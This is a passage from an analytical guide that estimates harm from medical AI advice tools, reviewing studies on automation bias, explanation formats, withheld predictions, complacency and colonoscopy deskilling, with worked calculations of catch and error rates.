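The AI tool nearly tripled the share of people who named the condition correctly. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) reports figures of 7.9% in the control group, 22.8% with the AI and 36.2% with the dermatologists' list. The AI also made people more willing to guess, with 62.3% offering a name compared with 41.2% in the control group. Subtracting the correct names shows that the AI also increased wrong self-diagnoses, from 33.3% to 39.5%.

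Knowing the name of a skin condition did little to help people choose what to do next. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* reports that 60.10% of the control group chose an appropriate next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent appointment, compared with 62.95% of those given the dermatologists' list. The AI tool brought no statistically significant improvement.

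So even with a list that was right every time, about 37% of next steps were wrong. This is a very high estimate of m, but about 40% of next steps were also wrong in the control group, so the tool caused few of the mistakes that followed a right list and merely failed to prevent the rest. The mistakes it failed to prevent belong in H and cancel out in the comparison with having no tool.

The tool also never recommended a next step, because its designers wanted to avoid being prescriptive. The information it displayed depended only on the condition's name, not on the severity of the case. An evaluator could count the missing recommendation in e as an error of omission, or treat the output as correct and count the user's mistake in m, but doing both would count the same harm twice.

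The direction of the mistakes matters more than their number. People using the AI tool chose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would have in 30% of cases, compared with 27% in the control group. A familiar-sounding name may reassure someone whose own case is unusually severe. Some of the three-point increase may instead come from errors in the AI's list of predictions. If the increase held in ordinary use, about 30 more people per 1,000 would wait longer than they should, even though more users would know what they had.

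### What the same people would do without the tool

These numbers are less alarming when compared with what people do now. In Bean's experiment, more than half of the participants using a chatbot chose the wrong course of action, but so did the control group. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* puts accuracy at around 43% for all groups. Most of the control group relied on internet searches or their own knowledge, and they were better at naming a relevant condition, at 47% compared with at most 34.5% for chatbot users. On a web page, the researchers conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgment. That is fair for naming conditions, but injuries depend mainly on what people do next, and the experiment found no clear difference between the groups in choosing a course of action.

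In the two experiments, the chatbots made people worse at naming conditions and the skin tool made them better. One reason may be that the skin tool started from a photograph, so users didn't have to know which facts to report. The usefulness of the alternative, a web search, also differed. It was a strong alternative in Bean's scenarios, which described mostly common conditions that many people could recognize or look up. It is weaker for skin conditions because they are hard to search for in words. Someone with red dots on their legs is unlikely to type "palpable purpura", the medical term.

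Other people would have used an online symptom checker, but these also vary too much in accuracy to serve as a single baseline. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025), a systematic review of 19 studies, found that their accuracy ranged from 11.5% to about 90%. Many people would not have seen a specialist. Lutton cites an estimate that dermatologists evaluate only 28% of reported skin conditions.

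Within one group of users, a tool can improve some people's decisions and worsen others', depending on what they would have done without it. Suppose 1,000 people adopt a tool that leads them to the right next step 61% of the time. Without it, 600 of them would have searched the web and been right 60% of the time, and 400 would have phoned a nurse and been right 85% of the time (an invented figure). With the tool, the searchers make six more right decisions and the callers make 96 fewer. A trial that compared the tool only with web searches would show the small benefit but miss the larger loss.

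None of these experiments can show how many people belong to the second group, because participants used the source the researchers assigned and none had to decide whether to call a doctor about real symptoms. Sayres and Liu also describe a study of 110 people with their own skin problems, but each saw a clinician immediately after using the app. To find out whether a tool replaces a web search or a doctor, an evaluator has to ask its users what they would have done that day without it and check whether they still called a doctor.

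## Record how the advice is presented

A catch rate measured with one interface may not hold for another. In Xu's mole experiment, people caught fewer of the same system's errors when its predictions came with written explanations than when they came with only a confidence level. Developers often make changes like this, such as adding a paragraph of reasoning, hiding answers the system is unsure of, or asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing the software's.

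### Written explanations

An explanation gives the reader something to check. If the stated reason for prescribing a drug is high cholesterol, a doctor can look at the blood test. An explanation also gives the reader a reason to agree, and a language model can write equally fluent reasons for right and wrong answers.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured both effects. They gave 15 written cases to each of 257 Chinese medical students in their fourth to sixth years and asked which of five drugs was correct. For each case, the students divided 100 points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and divided the points again. Half of the students also saw an explanation with the recommendation. The recommendations were right about 73% of the time.

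| Average points on the correct drug | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 87.4 | 14.3 |
| With explanation | 93.7 | 9.4 |

Explanations made students more likely to choose GPT-4o's answer, whether or not it was correct. Because GPT-4o was right 73% of the time, explanations raised students' average accuracy by 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points. GPT-4o's accuracy would have to fall below about 44% before explanations lowered the average. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally. If mistakes made after wrong advice do more than about three and a half times as much harm as mistakes made after right advice, explanations increase total harm.

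The explanations mainly hurt students who had favored the correct drug before they saw the wrong advice. Afterward, these students had an average of 35.7 points on the correct drug without explanations and 21.3 with them. Students who had been wrong from the start had few points on it to lose, and ended with 4.9 without explanations and 3.6 with them.

Knowing more protected students less when the wrong advice came with explanations. Khanna and colleagues split the students by how often their first answers were right and how sure they were. Among the unsure students, the more accurate half had 22.4 points on the correct drug after unexplained wrong advice, compared with 10.6 for the less accurate half. With explanations, the figures were 10.0 and 7.6. These subgroups are small and the interaction is not statistically significant, so the pattern needs confirmation.

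Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only to weaker users. They estimate a gain of 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing them to everyone, but the 4.7 is the gain among the weaker half alone. The other half would see no explanations and gain nothing, so the average over all users would be about 2.4, less than the 3.3 from showing explanations to everyone. Their data support hiding explanations only from the able but unsure students, who lost 0.7 points overall.

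### Heat maps

With images, the explanation is often a heat map. In principle, the map could expose a faulty model, because a doctor can see whether the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with respiratory failure. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps for this model highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia.

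Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. The Hospitalist reports that biased AI predictions lowered this by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, so the maps recovered about 2 points. Most of the loss came from diagnosing conditions the patients didn't have. With a reasonably accurate model, clinicians gained 2.9 points without maps and 4.4 with them.

To catch the error, a clinician had to look at the map, understand that it showed what the model had used, and conclude that the prediction was worthless. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team intended the fault to be obvious, so a developer who relies on heat maps to reveal subtler faults needs better evidence. Specialists may gain little from heat maps even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons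 reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the influential areas raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

### Reasoning steps and lists

The experiment with GPT-4's unedited advice, mentioned earlier, compared three ways of presenting it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short history. One group had no advice. The others saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

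| Format | GPT-4 accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | Share who gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 65% | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was itself correct. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.)

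If these rates hold up, changing the format alone could lower c from about 70% to about 30%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others, while a chain of reasoning lets them find the faulty step.

The formats also led GPT-4 to make different mistakes. Its accuracy implies that, out of 20 cases, it was wrong in five when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list (judged by the first entry) and four when it gave a diagnosis with reasoning. Radiologists may have followed the list's errors more often because those errors were more plausible. In one case, the correct answer was a melanoma that had started in the eye and spread, and the list began with "metastatic carcinoma", which is similar.

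When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. This check also leaves the question open, because it gives little evidence about how readers handle wrong advice. The reported percentages fit a set of only eight cases, and the groups with advice were right on 90% to 96% of them, so GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all.

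Reasoning did not make these radiologists follow more errors, whereas explanations led Khanna's students to follow more of them. The radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience and could compare each step with the scan, which many students could not have done. But the tasks and the errors also differed, so expertise is only one possible reason for the different results. In the radiology experiment, the formats ranked similarly for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, and for generalists and specialists. All the radiologists were qualified, so this comparison doesn't extend to trainees.

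Short lists did no better in intensive care. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice was often poor. Always following the system's top recommendation would have led to one of the best treatments in only 31.8% of decisions.

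Physicians who saw that single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without advice. The rate was 47.9% with two or three options to consider and 42.9% with options to avoid. None of the three formats differed significantly from no advice, but the single recommendation was significantly better than the options to avoid. Warnings also caused physicians to omit treatments. When the options to avoid were poor advice, physicians chose one of the listed treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without advice.

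Many physicians who received a single poor recommendation followed it only in part. They chose a similar plan, often keeping the suggested fluids but changing the drugs, and these plans were among the best much more often than less similar ones. An evaluator who records only "followed" or "not followed" will misjudge such decisions. It is safer to score the treatment the physician finally chose, because a partly changed plan may correct the error or keep the dangerous part.

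### Percentages

Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing a percentage beside each answer makes explanations more dangerous. Half of their students saw GPT-4o's top two drugs with a percentage for each, such as 70% and 30%, and the other half saw only one recommendation. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered scores by 6.6 points among students who saw percentages and by 3.1 points among the others.

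In the totals, however, percentages went with better results after wrong advice. When the advice came with an explanation, students who saw percentages had 11.6 points on the correct drug, compared with 7.3 for those who saw one recommendation. Without an explanation, the figures were 18.2 and 10.4. Explanations therefore removed part of the advantage, and some of it may come from the extra drug on the screen, which was sometimes the correct one. When GPT-4o was right, students who saw percentages had 3 to 4 fewer points on the correct drug than those who saw one recommendation.

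The two losses, 6.6 and 3.1, have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.1 points, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The paper's tables also give different counts of the decisions that came with right advice (2,827 in most places and 2,699 in another), and nearly all of the discrepancy is in the group with percentages. An evaluator shouldn't raise or lower c based on this comparison.

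### Withholding uncertain advice

A system can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong, which engineers call *selective prediction*. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that users who get no answer will decide as they would have without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, by Jabbour and colleagues, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians.

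For each patient with respiratory failure, the software made separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians then decided whether to treat each condition. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the software replaced some predictions, nearly all of them wrong, with a message that it deferred to the clinician. The results below cover only the predictions marked for withholding.

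| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to their level without AI. But clinicians missed more needed treatments than they did without AI, and as many as when they were shown the wrong predictions. These extra misses matter because undertreating respiratory failure may do more harm than overtreating it.

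Perhaps clinicians who saw no prediction for heart failure assumed the patient didn't have it, particularly with a confident pneumonia prediction still on the screen. They had all ticked a box confirming that a missing prediction did not rule out the condition. Lyell's students made a similar mistake when the prescribing software gave no alert, although it had not displayed a notice that it was abstaining.

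Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, who have longer training. Withholding them recovered 13 of the 18 points but only 2 of the 10. Previous use of clinical decision support seemed to matter more for how clinicians did when predictions were withheld. Clinicians who had used such tools before recovered all of their 9-point loss, and their rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without AI. Clinicians who had never used them recovered 3 of 12 points, and their rate of missed treatments was 13 points higher. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians. Profession can't fully explain the difference, though, because physicians as a group recovered so little.

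These results are close to a best case, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The software hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right. A real product has to estimate which of its answers are wrong, and some systems do this badly. In Khanna's data, about half of GPT-4o's answers were high-confidence, and 74.4% of those were right, compared with 73.4% of all its answers. Hiding the other half would have removed a lot of good advice and left about half of the errors visible.

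An evaluator should keep withheld cases in the calculation as a class of their own, with their own rate of missed problems.

### Who answers first

A product can show its advice at once or ask for the user's own answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried both orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to give its own opinion. The system then summarized where its opinion and the physician's agreed and differed.

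Physicians scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before the AI and 85% when the AI answered first. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, and years of experience made no clear difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

That result mostly reflects good advice, so it is limited evidence against asking physicians to decide first. GPT-4 alone scored higher than either group, so a physician who deferred to it would usually have gained. In the group that answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the AI's input and fell in 12. The 12 declines don't give a catch rate, because Everett and colleagues did not report how often physicians followed wrong outputs.

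The order also changed the AI's advice. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and GPT-4 often repeated them, which made its list a poor check on their diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of language models on 61 published cases, with and without notes from an imaginary clinician who had not thought of the right diagnosis. With the notes, the models included the right diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro. For GPT-5, it was 10.4 points with extra reasoning turned off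 and 1.7 to 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings.

Novices are more likely to type in a wrong idea, so the same system gives them more wrong outputs. When an output repeats their idea, they see no disagreement that would prompt them to check it. Developers can reduce the effect by withholding the user's opinion from the model until it has answered. Adding a sentence that told the model the clinician was unsure also helped. In the three models Lopez and colleagues tried this on, the right diagnosis appeared about as often as it had without the misleading notes, or slightly more often.

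Other designs require users to commit to an answer before they see any advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports this approach, but according to its discussion section, people may also cling to their first answer when the advice is good. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed patients before seeing an AI's suggestions. After seeing them, the specialists corrected 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses and occasionally gave up a right one. Committing first doesn't always protect people from bad advice. All of Khanna's students had done so, and many who were right still moved most of their points to the wrong drug.

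Whether a decide-first step helps overall depends on e. Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and the step makes users catch 10 more of every 100 wrong answers but also reject 2 more of every 100 right ones. Over 1,000 answers, users would avoid 50 × 0.1 = 5 errors and make 950 × 0.02 = 19 new ones, which H would not include. The step would be worthwhile only if the avoided errors were on average about four times as harmful as the new ones.

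### What to write down

An evaluator who reports a catch rate should attach screenshots of a right output, a wrong one and a withheld one, exactly as users saw them. The report should also state:

- how many recommendations appear and in what order
- the form of any explanation or confidence figure
- whether users answer before or after the advice appears, and whether their answer goes into the model's input
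- the model version, its instructions and its reasoning setting
- what users had been told about the tool, and any training or earlier experience with it

The record should describe what happened as well as what the designers intended. In Everett's trial, six of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first did not always follow the procedure, and in 10% of that group's cases GPT-4 left out the summary comparing the two opinions.

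Some later changes affect mainly c, and others affect e as well:

| Change to the product | What to measure again |
|---|---|
| New, removed or rewritten explanations | c, and how often users reject right advice |
| A list in place of one recommendation, or the reverse | e, c and m, after deciding what counts as one output |
| Withholding some answers | missed problems in those cases, compared with no tool |
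| Requiring users to decide first | c, and how often users reject right advice |
| Sending the user's opinion to the model | e, separately for right and wrong opinions, and c |
| A new model or reasoning setting with the same screen | e, and c if the new errors differ in kind or the explanations read differently |

The evaluator can take a new measurement without repeating the whole study, by showing comparable users the old and new versions of the same wrong outputs. Detecting a fall in c from 70% to 30%, about the size of the gap between formats in Spitzer's experiment, takes about 20 independent readings per version. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 390, and more if several people read the same errors. A small test after each update can therefore rule out a large fall in the catch rate but not a moderate one.

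## Allow for rarer errors, growing trust and lost skill

The catch rate, c, depends partly on the system's error rate, e, so an evaluator who puts a lower e into the formula for H can't assume that c has stayed the same. People find a smaller share of targets when targets are rare, and they check a tool less once it has proved reliable. Reader studies, in which a large share of the advice is wrong, therefore tend to overestimate c for ordinary use, and each improvement in the system can make the estimate more outdated.

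### Rare targets are easier to miss

Psychologists have studied the first problem in people searching for weapons in luggage or tumors in scans. In the original experiment, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%. People then missed 30% of targets, up from 7%, an increase known as the *low-prevalence effect*.

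In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. They added them slowly enough to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

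The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, since no patient depended on the result. Interruptions in the clinic could still explain part of the gap.

According to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people can generally tell targets from harmless objects about as well when targets are rare as when they are common. But they want stronger evidence before they report a rare target. A leading theory holds that they also give up searching sooner.

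A clinician who checks AI advice is also looking for a rare target, a wrong output. None of these experiments involved AI errors, so any adjustment to c rests on analogy, but we can estimate its rough size from the mammogram study, where the odds of a miss about tripled, from 12:88 to 30:70. If specialists followed half of the wrong outputs in a reader study where half of the advice was wrong, their odds of a miss were 50:50. Tripling those odds gives 75:25, so in ordinary use they would catch about 25% of wrong outputs rather than 50%.

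The adjustment may be too large for users who seldom find out whether the advice was right. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback on their accuracy. People who are repeatedly told they were right to find nothing seem to learn to expect nothing. Users who get no feedback may not learn to expect this, but they also won't find out about the wrong answers they have accepted.

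Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined the judgments of up to seven people labeling images. Larger groups usually missed fewer targets, but in one study they missed more when only 10% of the images contained a target. This happens when most individuals miss the target. If each reviewer independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote of three misses 65%. If a single objection triggers a second look, the three miss only 22%, but they also raise more false alarms.

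### Trust after a run of good advice

*Complacency* is the habit of checking an automated system too little because it usually works. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute it to how people with several tasks divide their attention, giving less to the task a reliable machine is handling and more to the ones that seem to need it. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice doesn't cure it.

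Checking less can also be a reasonable use of time. Suppose checking an output takes two minutes and catches every error. A clinician then spends 40 minutes on average to find each error when 5% of outputs are wrong, and 400 minutes, nearly seven hours, when 0.5% are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

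Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much people adjust their reliance to the errors they see. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success.

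| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try if the tool kept succeeding at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The people who saw one-fifth as many errors bid only 29% more, so reliance rose, as expected, but by much less than the error rate fell. Some of their caution may have come from doubts about the instructions they had to write for the tool. The bids also measure willingness to use a tool, not to accept a particular wrong answer, so they can't be converted into a catch rate.

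Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones. The average bids, 23 and 25 cents, were not statistically different. An evaluator therefore shouldn't count on an occasional silly mistake to keep users on guard.

These participants saw every error and a summary of the total, whereas ordinary users adjust only to the errors they notice. If 5% of a system's answers are wrong and users catch a fifth of those, the system appears to them to be wrong 1% of the time. Novices notice the fewest errors, so they see the least reason to become more careful.

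It is less clear how quickly trust grows. The residents mentioned earlier did not accept more incorrect suggestions after a run of correct ones, but they worked through a set of written cases rather than treating patients over several months.

### Time pressure

In the tumor-cell experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues gave the pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the 20 images, both with and without AI. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test requires.

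The experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assisted estimates (the 7% mentioned earlier), 19 under time pressure and 19 without it. In another 29, they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Since the 560 include estimates where the AI was right, the share of wrong advice that experts followed must have been higher than 7%.

The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured *anchoring*, people's tendency to stay too close to a number they have been shown. On average, the experts moved 48% of the way from their own first estimate to the AI's without the countdown, and 54% with it. Greater reliance doesn't necessarily produce more wrong decisions. An expert whose own estimate was 20% and who saw an AI estimate of 40% would end at about 30% without the countdown and 31% with it, both on the wrong side of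 the threshold.

Rosbach and colleagues also report that time pressure made the errors worse, but the difference could easily be chance. Among the 38 harmful changes, the final estimates were off by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 with it. Each group had only 19 errors, and they varied widely. The extra reliance is too small to explain the 8.4-point difference, because moving another 6% of the way toward the AI's number adds at most 6 points.

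AI still reduced the experts' average error, from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A tool can therefore help people most when they are hurried, even as they rely on it more. Earlier experiments outside medicine had mixed results on whether time pressure increases reliance, and interruptions made no clear difference to Lyell's students. A countdown also poorly imitates the pressure in a hospital, which comes from the number of cases waiting. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to measure c at the users' normal workload than to subtract a fixed amount for busy clinics.

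### Colonoscopists working without AI

Catching an error takes skill as well as attention, and people who leave a task to a machine may lose the skill. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

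In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors averaged 27.6 years' experience. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

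On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that began after the AI arrived would have measured a gain of 2.9 points. But the rate was 3.1 points lower than at the same centers before they had AI, although this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the drop in unaided performance is real, an evaluator needs a baseline from before the tool's introduction, because switching the tool off for a day no longer shows how well users performed before they had it.

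There are good reasons to doubt that the doctors lost skill. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening program, and the centers used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more rushed, and their patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

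Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, call this "skill reallocation". Doctors who expect the AI to find growths may spend their attention on other parts of the examination. This is harmless while the AI works but dangerous when it is off or wrong, so they recommend regular practice without it.

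The two centers with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops. This is probably due in part to regression to the mean, in which unusually good results are followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why rates fell further at some centers than at others, but not why they fell at all four. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed at about six per 100 examinations, so the drop in the overall rate may exaggerate the harm to patients. In their reply to critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe the work as a source of hypotheses rather than a definitive result.

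Later studies have not reproduced the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
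|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. After AI was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain after the removal almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination, because the three with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase. For experienced doctors, the results are hard to reconcile with a lasting loss as large as the Polish one. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if AI changes people's habits only during periods when they use it. The Norwegian measure would also miss a change confined to very small growths.

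A Japanese study is closer to the Polish design. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) compared rooms with and without AI at one hospital for three years and found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors might have improved for other reasons during that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

The question is least settled for trainees, who may never acquire the skill. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, identifies the effect of training with AI on later unaided performance as the priority for research. An evaluator can't assume that in ten years today's trainees will match the catch rate of today's specialists.

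### When a better system would do more harm

Suppose a developer reduces errors tenfold, from 50 to 5 per 1,000 answers, and users become so trusting that the share they act on doubles, from 40% to 80%:

- before: 50 × 0.4 = 20 errors acted on
- after: 5 × 0.8 = 4 errors acted on

Users are half as careful by this measure, but the errors they act on still fall fivefold. With subscript 1 for the old version and 2 for the new, wrong outputs do more harm after the improvement only if

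e₂(1 − c₂)s₂ > e₁(1 − c₁)s₁

which is the same as

(1 − c₂)/(1 − c₁) × s₂/s₁ > e₁/e₂

In words, the increase in the share acted on, multiplied by the increase in the chance of injury, must exceed the factor by which errors fell. (The harm from misread right answers hardly changes, because their number rises only from 950 to 995.)

Users can't act on more than 100% of errors, which limits how much growing trust can increase harm. If s stays the same, harm cannot rise as long as the error rate falls by at least the old catch rate. For users who caught 50% of errors, halving the error rate is enough, even if they stop checking altogether. For users who caught 90%, the error rate must fall by 90% to give the same guarantee. Careful experts therefore have the most to lose from complacency, because novices who already follow most wrong answers can't become much more trusting.

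The chance of injury may not stay the same, because developers tend to remove the obvious errors first. In the earlier example with 40 obvious and ten subtle errors, users followed eight of the subtle ones and there were 4.2 injuries in total. Removing all 40 obvious errors cuts the error rate by 80%. If users then trust the system enough to follow all ten subtle errors, half of which cause injury, the total rises to 5. This increase occurs even though users had caught only 76% of the original errors.

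Wider use can also raise the total number of harms. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while the number of applications triples, so harmful approvals rise by half. Whether people are worse off overall depends on what would have happened to the additional cases without the system.

Lost skill adds harm when the tool isn't available. In the tenfold example, the improvement prevents 16 errors per 1,000 answers. If it also led users to make 6 more errors per 100 unaided cases, about 270 unaided cases for every 1,000 aided ones would cancel the gain, assuming equally serious errors. The six-point figure comes from the Polish study and is used here only to show the scale.

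The experiments on rare targets fall far short of meeting the condition. When Wolfe and colleagues made targets 50 times rarer, people missed about four times as large a share of them, but total misses still fell from 35 to 3 per 1,000 searches. In the mammogram study, misses fell from 60 to 3 per 1,000. If people respond to rare AI errors in the same way, large improvements in accuracy will still reduce harm.

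Outside medicine, one experiment did find that a better AI tool can lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave professional recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality as they reviewed résumés. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. The experiment measured accuracy, not injury.

The closest clinical evidence comes from a letter that reinterprets the Japanese colonoscopy data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026). It points out that although the adenoma detection rate held up with and without AI, doctors using AI found fewer adenomas of 6 millimeters or more, and the rate of invasive cancer was more than twice as high in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of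 dangerous ones. If so, a good overall detection rate would be hiding a serious harm. But patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and because invasive cancer is often plainly visible, such a large gap could mean that sicker patients were examined without AI.

A much larger randomized trial gives no sign of such an effect in breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez describes, 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or by the standard two readers. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. If the AI had made readers careless, more cancers would have surfaced between screenings, but the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show what happens when a hospital replaces a good system with a better one. Testing the condition directly would require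 giving similar users the old and new versions long enough for their habits to change.

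## Apply the estimate to a different group of users

An evaluator rarely has a catch rate measured on the people who will use a tool. More often, the evaluator has a published experiment on one set of users, and a hospital wants to give the tool to another. If the experiment reported its results by group, the evaluator can reweight them to match the hospital's staff, much as a pollster corrects a sample that contains too many retired people.

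### The procedure

1. Divide the users into groups by their skill at the task.
2. Estimate each group's catch rate for each type of error.
3. Weight each group by its share of the tool's outputs, and each type of error by how often the tool makes it on that group's questions.
4. State a range around the result.

The number of errors acted on per output is the sum of w·e(1 − c) over every combination of group and error type, where w is the group's share of the outputs. Multiplying each term by its own chance of injury, s, before summing gives the first part of H. The second part, which covers right answers that users misapply, must also be weighted by w.

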